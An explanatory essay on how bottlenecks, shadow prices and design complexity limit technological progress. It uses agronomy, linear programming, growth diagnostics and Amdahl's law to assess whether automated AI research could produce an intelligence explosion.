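# Bottlenecks in technological progress and what they imply for an intelligence explosion

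## What it means to say that the hardest step sets the pace

A bottleneck is a slow step or scarce input that limits the output of a whole process. Engineers look for bottlenecks in factories and agronomists in soils. Economists and AI researchers now use the idea to argue about how fast artificial intelligence could improve itself.

Suppose a laboratory paper takes one day of summarising earlier papers and then 29 days of pipetting, and neither task is any use without the other. Software that summarises a hundred times faster cuts the first task to about a quarter of an hour, but the paper still takes just over 29 days. A robot that doubles the speed of the pipetting cuts the total from 30 days to fifteen and a half. The durations are invented, but the two tasks come from *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The essay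 applies the same reasoning to an imagined economy in which people only write think-pieces and construct buildings. If AI makes the writing a hundred times faster, the economy might only double in size. This is roughly the result if each activity takes half of all labour and people want the two in fixed proportions. The labour needed to produce one bundle of both falls from 1 to 0.505, so the same workforce produces 1.98 times as much.

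Three separate claims build on cases like these:

1. Technological progress goes at the pace of its hardest step.
2. A resource is worth most at the binding constraint, the limit that actually holds output down.
3. Bottlenecks therefore decide whether an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, would reach physical limits quickly. Some writers conclude that it would, others that it would not.

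The claim about value does not follow from the claim about pace alone, though people often treat the two as the same. It also requires that the added resource can ease the constraint in question. If the 29 days in the laboratory consist mostly of waiting for cells to grow, a second technician saves no time there, however slow the step is, while a second reader might still save half a day on the summarising. The claim about AI requires a further premise about which constraint binds now.

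### Steps, inputs and slack

A *step* is a piece of work that a process requires. An *input* is something the process uses, such as labour, money, chips or phosphorus. A *constraint* is a limit on the supply of an input or on the speed of a step. It binds if loosening it slightly would raise output; otherwise it has *slack*, or unused room. Suppose the laboratory hires a separate reader, who prepares the next paper while the technicians pipette. A paper now comes out every 29 days, and the reader is idle for 28 of them. Faster reading, which saved almost a day per paper under the old arrangement, now saves no time.

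Inputs are *complements* if they have to be used together, like a pipette and the fluid that goes through it, and *substitutes* if one can replace the other, as a robot can replace a technician.

The "hardest" step can mean the one that takes longest today or the one that is hardest to speed up, and these may be different steps. The second meaning matters more for progress over decades, because a quick step that nobody can improve eventually becomes the slowest as the others improve. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had the second meaning in mind when they wrote, in a passage that The Gradient quotes, that growth may be held back by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

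### The minimum rule

The strictest version of the idea comes from agriculture. Textbooks usually credit it to the German chemist Justus von Liebig, but *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) finds it in an 1828 article by the agronomist Carl Sprengel. Sprengel was trying to explain why salt improved some fields and did nothing for others. He reasoned that if a plant needs twelve substances, it will not grow when one is missing and will grow poorly when one is in short supply. A field that already has enough salt, or that lacks something else, therefore gains nothing from more salt.

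Liebig's 1855 version had three parts. Soil that lacks one constituent a crop needs is barren for that crop. Under equal atmospheric conditions, yields rise in proportion to the mineral nutrients in the manure. In soil already rich in those nutrients, adding more does not raise yields.

In modern notation, if one unit of output needs a₁ units of the first input, a₂ of the second and so on, and the available amounts are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then

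output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ).

Dividing supply by need matters because scarcity here is relative to need. Suppose a tonne of grain takes 20 kilograms of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus, and a field can supply 100 kilograms of nitrogen and 12 of phosphorus. The nitrogen is enough for five tonnes but the phosphorus is enough for only three, so the field yields three. Adding 40 kilograms of nitrogen would not change the harvest, while adding 4 kilograms of phosphorus would raise it by a tonne. Once the phosphorus reaches 20 kilograms, nitrogen limits the harvest, and any further phosphorus is wasted.

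A British turnip trial of Liebig's time shows a similar change in which nutrient was scarce. Two plots without manure gave 320 and 340 hundredweight per acre. Three hundredweight of superphosphate, a phosphorus fertiliser, raised the crop to 480, but ten hundredweight gave only 490. Guano, which also contains nitrogen and potash, gave 630, though it supplied no more phosphate than two hundredweight of superphosphate. Some other nutrient had evidently become the scarce one, but the trial could not show which.

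How literally should one take the rule? Even in biology it is only approximate. Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, derived it from the chemistry of enzyme reactions and found that it was the crudest of three possible simplifications. It works out how fast an organism would grow if only nutrient A were limited, does the same for nutrient B, and takes the lower figure. A rival formula, the additive model, lets both shortages slow growth at once:

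- minimum rule: growth = min(A/(K_A + A), B/(K_B + B))
- additive model: growth = 1/(1 + K_A/A + K_B/B)

Growth here is a fraction of its maximum, and K is the amount of a nutrient that allows half the maximum when the other nutrient is unlimited. Suppose a plant has A equal to K_A and B equal to twice K_B, so A is scarcer. Growth is 50% of the maximum under the minimum rule and 40% under the additive model. Doubling B, the plentiful nutrient, changes nothing under the minimum rule but raises growth to 44% under the additive model. Doubling A instead raises growth to 67% under the minimum rule and 50% under the additive model.

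Tang and Riley then fitted the formulas to eight sets of growth data. All three did about equally well on the two sets for algae. The other six sets covered sedge, reed grass and cattail grown with varying amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus. The minimum rule fitted these poorly because both nutrients were limiting growth together. So other inputs can affect growth even when the scarcest one matters most. How much they ease a bottleneck depends on how easily they can replace the scarce input, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

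### Required steps and alternative routes

The minimum rule applies where a process needs every input. Many processes offer a choice instead, and there the easiest route sets the pace. Three tasks that take 2, 5 and 20 days show how much depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Total time | If the 20-day task goes twice as fast | If the 2-day task goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All required, one after another | 27 days | 17 days | 26 days |
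| All required, side by side | 20 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| Any one of them is enough | 2 days | 2 days | 1 day |

In the last row, the hardest task is irrelevant because nobody has to do it. For example, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that railways had little impact on growth because, as The Gradient summarises the finding, they were only a bit better than canals and roads. A shortage of railways would probably not have been the bottleneck of the nineteenth century, because goods could travel in other ways.

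Real processes mix the two patterns. They have required steps, but each step may have several routes through it, so a step is only as hard as its easiest known route. For example, AI developers have relied heavily on internet text for training data, and the supply is limited. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which models generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from whether the attempts succeed. This has worked in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer quickly. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and costly experiment, so this alternative may not be available. In much of the disagreement about bottlenecks, both sides accept that a step is slow but disagree about whether it is necessary.

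### Diminishing returns and physical limits

Two other things slow progress and are easily confused with a bottleneck. One is *diminishing returns*, where each further gain takes more effort than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes two forms that economists build into models of research. The "fishing-out effect" is that later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. The "stepping-on-toes effect" is that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.

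Bottlenecks and fishing-out have different remedies. Adding one particular input relieves a bottleneck, and until that input arrives, adding more of the others does little. With fishing-out, each advance takes more work than the last, but no single input is missing, so progress remains possible. If one doubling of a chip's speed takes 10 years of a researcher's work, the next 20 and the one after that 40, a team must double in size each time to keep up the same pace.

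At a *physical limit* no gain is possible at any price. A commenter on the forum post *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* pointed to communication around the Earth, which reached the speed of light many decades ago. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, half the Earth's circumference, and no amount of research will get a message along that path sooner. (Signals in glass fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so cables still have some room for improvement.)

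Limits also give little warning. Ord uses the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where A is the level of the technology and k its initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, A still grows at 99% of the initial rate. Halfway up it grows at 50%, and at the ceiling it stops. A long record of steady growth is therefore compatible with a ceiling ten times higher than today's level or a million times higher. Chan and colleagues expect computational and physical limits to end any acceleration of AI progress eventually, and they regard the distance to those limits as uncertain.

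### Intelligence explosion and effective compute

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term *intelligence explosion* in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building systems than the one before. Ord calls any such process recursive self-improvement, even if the gains soon fizzle out, so self-improvement alone is not an explosion. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less.

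*Compute* is computing power, measured in operations or in the chips that supply them. Better software achieves the same result with fewer operations, so *effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gains from software. An *order of magnitude*, or OOM, is a factor of ten. OOMs add when quantities multiply, so ten times as many chips (one OOM) running software that needs a hundredth of the operations (two OOMs) provide a thousand times the effective compute (three OOMs). Multiplying the two factors is a simplification because they are not fully independent. As Chan and colleagues note, some software improvements bring large gains only when compute is already plentiful.

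AI could feed back into effective compute through three loops:

- **Software.** AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, and the improved systems go back to work on the same chips almost immediately.
- **Chip design.** AI systems design chips that perform more operations, but a factory has to make the new chips before anyone can use them.
- **Chip production.** AI systems and robots build more factories and more chips, which requires construction, machinery and materials.

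Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the "generation time". It is short for software and long for hardware, which usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Much of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

Whether any of these loops would run away depends on what currently limits AI progress. If skilled researchers are scarce, AI systems that do research ease the shortage directly. If chips for experiments are scarce, adding automated researchers would help little, much as adding nitrogen does little for a field that lacks phosphorus. Vinding objects in *When Machines Improve Machines* that strong versions of the explosion argument seem to assume that human software engineers are by far the main bottleneck, which he doubts.

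Chan and colleagues argue, on the other side, that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so a much larger workforce could plausibly speed it up a great deal. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second does not follow from it. Removing nine-tenths of the nitrogen from the grain field above would cut the harvest from three tonnes to half a tonne, yet adding nitrogen would not increase it. A collapse in output after a cut shows that an input is required, but whether that input is the binding constraint depends on what happens when more of it is added.

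## Why a resource is worth most at the binding constraint

The extra output gained from one more unit of a resource is its *shadow price*. In the grain field, where phosphorus was short, the shadow price of a kilogram of phosphorus was a quarter of a tonne of grain, and that of a kilogram of nitrogen was zero. Economists call this a price because it is the most grain a farmer should give up for another kilogram, whether or not anyone sells it. For simple enough problems, it is a theorem that only resources in short supply have a positive shadow price. For laboratories and economies, this is a rule of thumb that can fail in several ways.

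### A laboratory with two resources

The theorem belongs to *linear programming*, the mathematics of maximising a total when everything grows in proportion. A linear programme has an *objective*, the total to maximise, and a list of constraints. Suppose each project in a laboratory needs 2 researcher-weeks and 3 machine-days, and the laboratory has 100 researcher-weeks and 90 machine-days. If x is the number of projects, the problem is to maximise x subject to

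- 2x ≤ 100 (researcher-weeks)
- 3x ≤ 90 (machine-days)

A laboratory with enough researcher time for 50 projects but enough machine time for only 30 completes 30 and leaves 40 researcher-weeks unused. Another researcher-week would add nothing, while another machine-day would add a third of a project.

Why must the leftover resource have a price of exactly zero? UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VI* explain it with an imaginary buyer who wants the laboratory's entire stock. The buyer offers u for each researcher-week and v for each machine-day, counted in projects. The laboratory accepts only if the ingredients of a project fetch at least as much as the project itself, so 2u + 3v must be at least 1. The buyer wants the smallest possible bill, 100u + 90v. This second problem is the *dual* of the first. For any acceptable offer and any feasible number of projects,

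x ≤ 2x·u + 3x·v ≤ 100u + 90v.

So the laboratory can never produce more than the buyer would have to pay. The cheapest acceptable offer is u = 0 and v = 1/3, which makes the bill 30 projects, exactly the laboratory's best output. The duality theorem guarantees this match for every linear programme that has a solution. Once the two ends are equal, everything between them is equal too, and the right-hand half becomes

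(100 − 2x)u + (90 − 3x)v = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. At 30 projects the first term is 40u, so u must be zero. The unused amount of a resource multiplied by its shadow price is always zero, a property called *complementary slackness*.

A resource can also run out and still have a shadow price of zero. With 150 machine-days, machine time and researcher time both run out at 50 projects. An extra unit of either adds nothing on its own, but 3 machine-days and 2 researcher-weeks together add a whole project. Losing a machine-day still reduces output by a third of a project, and losing a researcher-week reduces it by half a project. Above 150 machine-days, only researcher time limits output, so extra machine time adds nothing and each extra researcher-week adds half a project.

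Chemists call the scarce ingredient the limiting reagent. Making one mole of aspirin takes one mole each of salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. If a flask holds one mole of the acid and two of the anhydride, only adding more acid would yield more aspirin, so only the acid has a positive shadow price.

### A choice of methods

Now give the laboratory a second way of working. Call the original projects machine-heavy, and suppose that a labour-heavy project, which counts for just as much, needs 4 researcher-weeks and only 1 machine-day. If z is the number of labour-heavy projects, the laboratory maximises x + z subject to

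- 2x + 4z ≤ 100
- 3x + z ≤ 90

The best mix is 26 machine-heavy and 12 labour-heavy projects, 38 in all, which uses up both resources. Each resource now has a shadow price of 0.2.

The extra 0.2 comes from a change in the mix of projects. With one more machine-day, the laboratory does 0.4 more machine-heavy projects and 0.2 fewer labour-heavy ones. This uses the extra machine-day and leaves the researchers' total time unchanged. An extra researcher-week shifts the mix the opposite way and raises output by the same 0.2.

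Lehigh University's *IE316 Lecture 12* describes how a firm can find the best mix of products by costing each one at the shadow prices of its ingredients. At the original prices of zero and a third, a labour-heavy project costs only a third of what it is worth. As the laboratory does more of these projects, researchers become scarce and their price rises. The process stops when both resources are priced at 0.2, because both kinds of project then cost exactly what they are worth: 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1 and 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. A third kind that needed 3 units of each resource would cost 1.2, so the laboratory should turn it down.

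How far the value spreads depends on the stocks. With 100 researcher-weeks throughout:

| Machine-days | Machine-heavy projects | Labour-heavy projects | Total | Value of an extra machine-day | Value of an extra researcher-week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 26 | 12 | 38 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both resources are worth adding anywhere between 25 and 150 machine-days. With a single method, at most one resource was ever worth adding on its own. The idea that one bottleneck holds all the value therefore fits a process with one fixed method. When people can choose between methods, they shift towards the one that uses less of the scarce resource, which makes the other resource scarcer. There may then be two or three binding constraints, none of them severe.

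### What an invention does to constraints

An invention can act like the labour-heavy method by giving people a new way to produce something, with its own constraints, that they can use instead of the old one. In the example, the labour-heavy method raises output from 30 projects to 38 without additional resources. The laboratory would have needed 24 more machine-days to get the same gain with the old method.

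The same invention would be useless to a laboratory with 200 machine-days and 100 researcher-weeks. Each researcher-week there is worth half a project, so a labour-heavy project would use resources that could have produced two ordinary ones. People adopt a technology when the constraints it adds are looser than the ones it removes, which depends on the resources they already have.

Banking, for example, can relieve a shortage of capital, but only where savers have something to lend and courts enforce contracts. If capital is scarce because a growing population consumes the whole surplus, banks have nothing to lend. If it is scarce because borrowers can default without penalty, banks have as much trouble getting repaid as any other lender. Banking solves the problem when savings and good projects both exist but their owners cannot find each other.

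We can also infer scarcity from the choices people make. If workers in one country do by hand what machines do in another, and investors in the first country earn higher returns, capital is probably scarcer there relative to labour. A general shortage of capital should affect many industries, so finding this pattern in textiles but not in milling would suggest a cause specific to textiles. The inference also assumes that both societies want roughly the same things, since a government that valued stability over growth might refuse machines it could easily afford.

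### From a shadow price to a decision

A shadow price measures the extra output from one more unit of a resource, and the choice of unit is arbitrary. A machine-day worth 1/3 of a project is the same as 24 machine-hours worth 1/72 of a project each. Someone with a budget needs to know the extra output per dollar, which is the shadow price divided by the cost of another unit.

In the laboratory with two methods, both shadow prices are 0.2, so an extra project takes either five more researcher-weeks or five more machine-days. If a researcher-week costs $3,000 and a machine-day $500, the extra project costs $15,000 if the laboratory hires and $2,500 if it rents machines. If a chip shortage raised the price of a machine-day to $5,000, renting would cost $25,000 and hiring would be cheaper, even though the shadow prices had not changed.

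If a laboratory has only one way to run its projects and machine time is the bottleneck, hiring adds nothing at any wage. Buying machine time is then better than hiring, however expensive it is, but it is worthwhile only if the time costs less than the value it adds. If a project is worth $6,000 and needs three machine-days, the laboratory should buy extra days only below $2,000 each. Sometimes no more machine time is for sale at any price. Once prices are considered, spending on a resource with slack is still wasted, but the constraint with the highest shadow price is not necessarily the best one to spend on.

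Shadow prices also hold only for small changes. UC San Diego's derivation of the rule that the gain equals the change in a resource times its shadow price has to assume that the change does not alter the shadow prices. In the single-method laboratory, the rule gives 40 more projects for 120 more machine-days, but the actual gain is 20 because the laboratory runs out of available researchers halfway through the increase.

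The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt built a method for factories around this shifting of the constraint, the *theory of constraints*, which he introduced in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)* gives its five steps:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Decide how to exploit it, that is, how to get the most out of it as it stands.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision.
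4. Elevate the constraint, for instance by buying capacity.
5. If the constraint has broken, start again, and do not let inertia become the new constraint.

The order of the steps reflects cost, so exploiting the constraint comes before any expensive upgrade, as Kettering University's *5 Steps to Understanding and Applying the Theory of Constraints* explains. If a tenth of the laboratory's machine time goes on failed runs, preventing them reduces the time needed per project from 3 machine-days to 2.7 and raises output from 30 projects to 33 without a purchase. Subordinating means researchers no longer start projects that would only wait in the queue. The warning about inertia applies at 150 machine-days, when a manager who has spent years buying machines may keep buying them.

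In *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps*, Pretorius finds the sequence too rigid. The steps give no clear test for when to move on or go back, and they don't specify where a manager would ideally want the constraint to be. The location matters because some resource will always be the constraint, and a firm may prefer one it can watch and plan around.

Another difficulty is that the value of a resource that is slow to build depends on its shadow price when it is ready, which somebody has to forecast. Suppose the single-method laboratory has ordered machines that will give it 180 machine-days next year, and training a researcher takes a year. Another researcher-week is worth nothing today, but next year each additional one will be worth half a project until the laboratory has 120 in total, so it should start training now.

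### Growth diagnostics

The best-known policy application concerns poor countries. By the early 2000s, many governments had carried out long lists of market reforms with disappointing results. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that a government with limited political capital should find the few constraints that limit growth most and work on those.

Their constraints are *distortions*, gaps between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. A tax can cause such a gap, and so can a market failure. Each distortion has a shadow price λ, the direct gain in welfare from reducing it slightly. The full effect of easing distortion j also includes its effects on the other distorted activities:

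gain = λⱼ + the sum of (λᵢ × the amount by which easing j narrows gap i).

The second part can be negative. Suppose a country has tariffs on steel and on cars. Cutting the steel tariff brings a direct gain, but it also makes car-making more profitable, which draws more resources into an industry that the car tariff has already made too large. If the distortion in cars is large enough, the country ends up worse off.

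Hausmann and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate most of these side effects in advance. They recommend targeting the largest λ, since side effects are less likely to cancel out a large direct gain. This is reasonable, though a reform with a large λ can still fail if it widens many other gaps at once. They also point out that the largest distortion may not have the largest λ. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing may do almost no harm in a country where nobody has a use for the money.

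Brazil and El Salvador show how the method works. Both had reformed heavily in the 1990s and were growing slowly, and both saved little. Prices showed that savings were scarcer relative to demand in Brazil, even though national savings over 1990–2000 averaged 18.7% of GDP there and only 15.6% in El Salvador. Brazil's real overnight interest rate was over 30% in 1998, and with foreign debt at 460% of exports, it had borrowed about as much as foreigners would lend. Salvadoran banks had more money than local borrowers wanted and were lending to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise.

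Hausmann and colleagues concluded that savings were the binding constraint in Brazil and that El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in. They reached the diagnosis for El Salvador largely by elimination. Taxes were moderate, inflation was low, and the country's institutions ranked well for its income, which left a shortage of new industries to replace cotton, coffee and sugar as the remaining explanation. For Brazil, the diagnosis implied that improving the investment climate, as the World Bank had recommended in 2002, would mostly push interest rates up, because it would raise the demand for savings without raising the supply.

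### How reliably can anyone find the constraint?

*Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists four signs of a binding constraint, taken from later work by Hausmann and co-authors. The constraint has a high shadow price, changing it changes the objective, people work to get around it, and those who depend least on the scarce resource do best. Hausmann illustrates the last sign with the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses are rare, which suggests that water is scarce.

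The economist Dani Rodrik concluded from the camel example that asking successful firms about their problems may mislead, because they are the ones that cope best with the real constraint. Hahn replied in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* that a camel would probably still worry about water. Hahn suggested separating the constraints on existing firms from those that keep new firms from appearing, but noted that data on which firms survive were too sparse to settle the matter.

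Several critics doubt that the method can single out a constraint. *Rethinking the growth diagnostics framework*, an Asian Development Bank blog post that the Inter-American Development Bank republished in 2016, argues that it seldom yields priorities. Roads, skills, finance and governance are poor in almost every developing country, and an analyst can make a case for any of them. Felipe and Usui (2008), in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warn that using the method indiscriminately can lead to misguided conclusions. According to Lippolis, they also object that it always treats more investment as the key to growth, although Hausmann and Rodrik's own earlier research had found that rising investment did not predict faster growth.

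Lippolis also reports an objection from Aghion and Durlauf that using prices as evidence fails when a factor lacks both supply and demand. In a country with few engineers and no firms that could employ them, engineers' wages are low, so the price test shows no shortage, yet engineers and firms together might transform the economy. The laboratory with 150 machine-days was in the same position, since each resource was worthless alone but the pair was worth a project.

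Other critics would keep the idea and change the procedure. The original method works down a decision tree, ruling out one branch at a time. *Evaluating recipes for development success* (Dixit 2006) proposes weighing many possible causes at once by their probabilities. Suppose finance is the binding constraint in 30% of comparable countries, and that high interest rates appear in 80% of those countries and in 20% of the rest. Seeing high rates then raises the probability that finance is the binding constraint from 30% to 63%. This is useful evidence, but a government that acted on it would still have a 37% chance of treating the wrong problem. Hausmann and later co-authors conceded that Dixit's approach was better in theory but kept the tree because it is easier to follow. Another economist, Rodriguez, asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two.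 The two-method laboratory gives some support to his suggestion, and reports by the framework's creators often recommend working on several constraints.

The Dominican Republic shows how a new constraint can emerge after a correct diagnosis. Modest reforms let tourism and export assembly plants grow in enclaves with their own security and rules, and the country had about a decade of fast growth. Banks also grew quickly, and a weak regulator could not control them. In the crisis that followed, bank losses added more than 20% of GDP to the public debt. Hausmann and colleagues interpret this as a rise in the shadow price of weak institutions as the economy grew. Lippolis doubts that their method, or any other, can predict such later constraints.

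### What a high price can and cannot do

The high value of a resource at the binding constraint partly counters the claim that progress goes at the pace of its hardest step. If a slow step holds up everything else, improving it pays well, so firms and inventors have a reason to work on it, and in some historical cases they did. The step that is slowest today may therefore attract the most effort and speed up the most.

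This works only if effort can loosen the constraint. Higher salaries, for example, don't make cell cultures grow faster. Even where supply can grow, a high price may not increase it. Brazil's high interest rates gave people a strong reason to save, but they also raised the government's interest bill, which offset whatever households added to national savings.

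## What makes one step slower than the rest

Whether effort can loosen a constraint depends on what makes the step hard. Besides taking longest or improving most slowly, a step can be the hardest because it costs most or because it is the least likely to succeed. A single project can have a different hardest step in each sense. Here is an invented drug programme:

| Step | Time for one attempt | Cost | Yearly fall in time needed | Chance of success |
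|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule | 1 year | $20 million | 20% | 10% |
| Lifetime safety study in rats | 2 years | $5 million | 0% | 90% |
| Building the factory | 3 years | $300 million | 10% | 95% |
| Trial in patients | 4 years | $100 million | 10% | 60% |

The trial takes the longest, the factory costs the most, and the search for a molecule fails most often. The rat study never gets faster because it has to follow each rat for its whole life. After seven years of improvement at these rates, the trial takes 1.9 years and the rat study has become the slowest step.

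A step can also be slow because each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If one team tests one molecule a year, and each has a 10% chance of working, the search takes ten years on average, longer than the clinical trial. Ten teams working at once would have a 65% chance of finding a molecule in the first year, at ten times the yearly cost. But if doctors have to follow each patient for years, ten simultaneous trials of the same drug would finish no sooner than one.

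### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and an improvement makes a share p of it go s times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part now takes p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If 90% of the work goes 1,000 times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of the original time, so the whole job goes about 9.9 times faster. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which here is 10, however much faster that share goes. Replacing the factor of 1,000 with a million would increase the overall speed-up by less than 1%.

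The step that was left alone, originally a tenth of the job, now accounts for 99% of the time the job still takes. Halving that step at the outset would have made the job only 5% faster, but halving it after the rest of the job has been sped up raises the overall speed-up from 9.9 times to 19.6 times. Improving a neglected step therefore becomes more valuable as the other steps get faster.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM. Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations, against colleagues who expected large gains from linking many processors. For about ten years, the overhead of managing data had made up some 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and this work seemed to have to be done in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size, so linked processors could be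 at most five to seven times as fast as a single one. He concluded that effort on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

Amdahl also suggested why bottlenecks last: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." This makes it less likely that a high shadow price will lead to a solution, because steps that are still slow after years of well-paid effort are mostly the ones that are hard to speed up. But Amdahl added that computer designers had so far overcome each obstacle in turn.

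Two decades later, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories reported speed-ups that the formula seemed to rule out. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three physics programs running on 1,024 processors, with sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for those shares, but the engineers got 1,016 to 1,021.

They had not made a fixed job finish a thousand times sooner. People who get a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem on it, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and the sequential part, such as loading the program, barely grows. If a run takes an hour on N processors and a share s′ of that hour is sequential, one processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N hours for the same work. With a sequential share of 10% and 1,000 processors, that is about 900 hours.

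Both formulas are correct. Amdahl's gives the time saved on a fixed job, and Gustafson's gives the extra work done in a fixed time. A weather forecaster may value the extra work, though a simulation 900 times larger need not be 900 times as useful. Someone who needs one result before starting the next task gets only Amdahl's gain, which matters for AI research wherever experiments must run in sequence.

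### A model of improvement by trial and error

Amdahl's law takes the speed-up of each step as given, so it cannot explain why some steps improve faster than others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation based on how a technology's parts depend on one another. They wanted to explain why a product's cost often falls by a steady percentage, typically about 20%, each time cumulative production doubles.

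Their imagined technology has n components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. A component can be a part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. Changing one component can force changes in others. Each attempt at innovation goes like this:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find its cluster, meaning all the components it affects, including itself.
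3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the redesign if the cluster's total cost is lower, and otherwise discard it.

The simplest case is a single component that affects only itself, where each attempt draws a new cost evenly from between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance of drawing a lower one is c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c × c/2. As the component gets cheaper, successes become rarer and each one saves less. Starting from a cost of 1, the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), which is a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

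In a cluster of d components, a redesign succeeds only if the d new costs add up to less than the old total. When costs are low, the chance of this is proportional to the old total raised to the power d. Improvement therefore slows more sharply when more components must be redesigned together, since halving the cost makes the next success half as likely if d is 1 but one-sixteenth as likely if d is 4.

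The model's other number, γ, describes how scarce cheap versions of a single component are. The chance that a random version costs less than c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. If γ is 1, versions below half the present cost are half as common as versions below the present cost; if γ is 2, they are a quarter as common. Combining the two effects, the average saving per attempt is proportional to cost^(γd + 1), and in the long run

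cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)).

This is a *power law*, meaning that each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by the same percentage. If γd is 3, the cut is 21%, close to the typical figure. That match only weakly supports the model, because γ is hard to measure independently and one can choose a value that fits. The exponent does not depend on the number of components, so a technology with more parts eventually gains as much from each doubling, though it takes longer to start improving.

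### The slowest-improving component

In a real design, clusters differ in size, and a component can improve through any cluster that contains it. Suppose that changing a pump disturbs five other parts, while changing a valve disturbs only one other part, the pump. The pump's own cluster has six members, but the pump can also get cheaper when someone redesigns the valve, which takes only two lucky draws, so the pump's value is 2.

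The *design complexity*, d*, is the highest such value among all the components:

d* = max over components of (size of the smallest cluster containing that component).

The exponent becomes 1/(γd*). Each component improves by its easiest route, but the technology needs every component, so the one with the hardest easiest route sets the long-run pace. With γ = 1:

| d* | Cost after a tenfold rise in attempts | Rise in attempts needed to halve the cost | Rise needed to cut the cost to a tenth |
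|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of its level | 2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 32% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 4 | 56% | 16 times | 10,000 times |

If a design's complexity, d*, is cut from 4 to 2, a tenfold rise in attempts lowers its cost to 32% of the starting level instead of 56%. If automated researchers made a thousand times as many attempts, the cost would fall to 3% of the starting level with the simpler design and 18% with the more complex one.

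Engineers get this benefit only if they simplify the component with the highest value. If one component has a value of 4 and six have a value of 2, simplifying any of the six does not change the long-run rate. If two components have a value of 4, engineers have to simplify both.

### Long plateaus and sudden drops

McNerney and colleagues simulated several technologies with seven components each, giving higher values to components that improved more slowly. In one technology, four components tied for slowest with a value of 2, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly because these four improved at different times. In another, the slowest component had a value of 4 and the next slowest had 2, and the total cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply.

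A single bottleneck causes this because the other components keep getting cheaper until the slow one accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. The total can then hardly fall until the new costs of the slow component and the three others in its cluster happen to come out low together. When they do, and γ is 1, each of the four costs on average a fifth of what the whole cluster cost before. The slow component is then 80% cheaper and the other three are more expensive, but those three soon improve again through smaller clusters, which brings the total down to about a fifth of its old level. The next success is then 5⁴ = 625 times less likely per attempt, so the next plateau is far longer.

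When a technology's slowest component limits its progress, a flat stretch in its record is poor evidence that it has reached a physical limit. The record also depends partly on luck, since two runs of the same simulation can show very different progress after the same number of attempts. Just after a large drop in cost, the component that had been second-slowest limits progress for a while.

### What directed effort would change

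Engineers choose components deliberately rather than at random. If they knew which of seven components was the bottleneck and worked almost entirely on it, they would make up to seven times as many useful attempts. With d* = 4 and γ = 1, the cost would be 61% of what it would be under random choice. This gain is worthwhile but happens only once, because the exponent stays the same.

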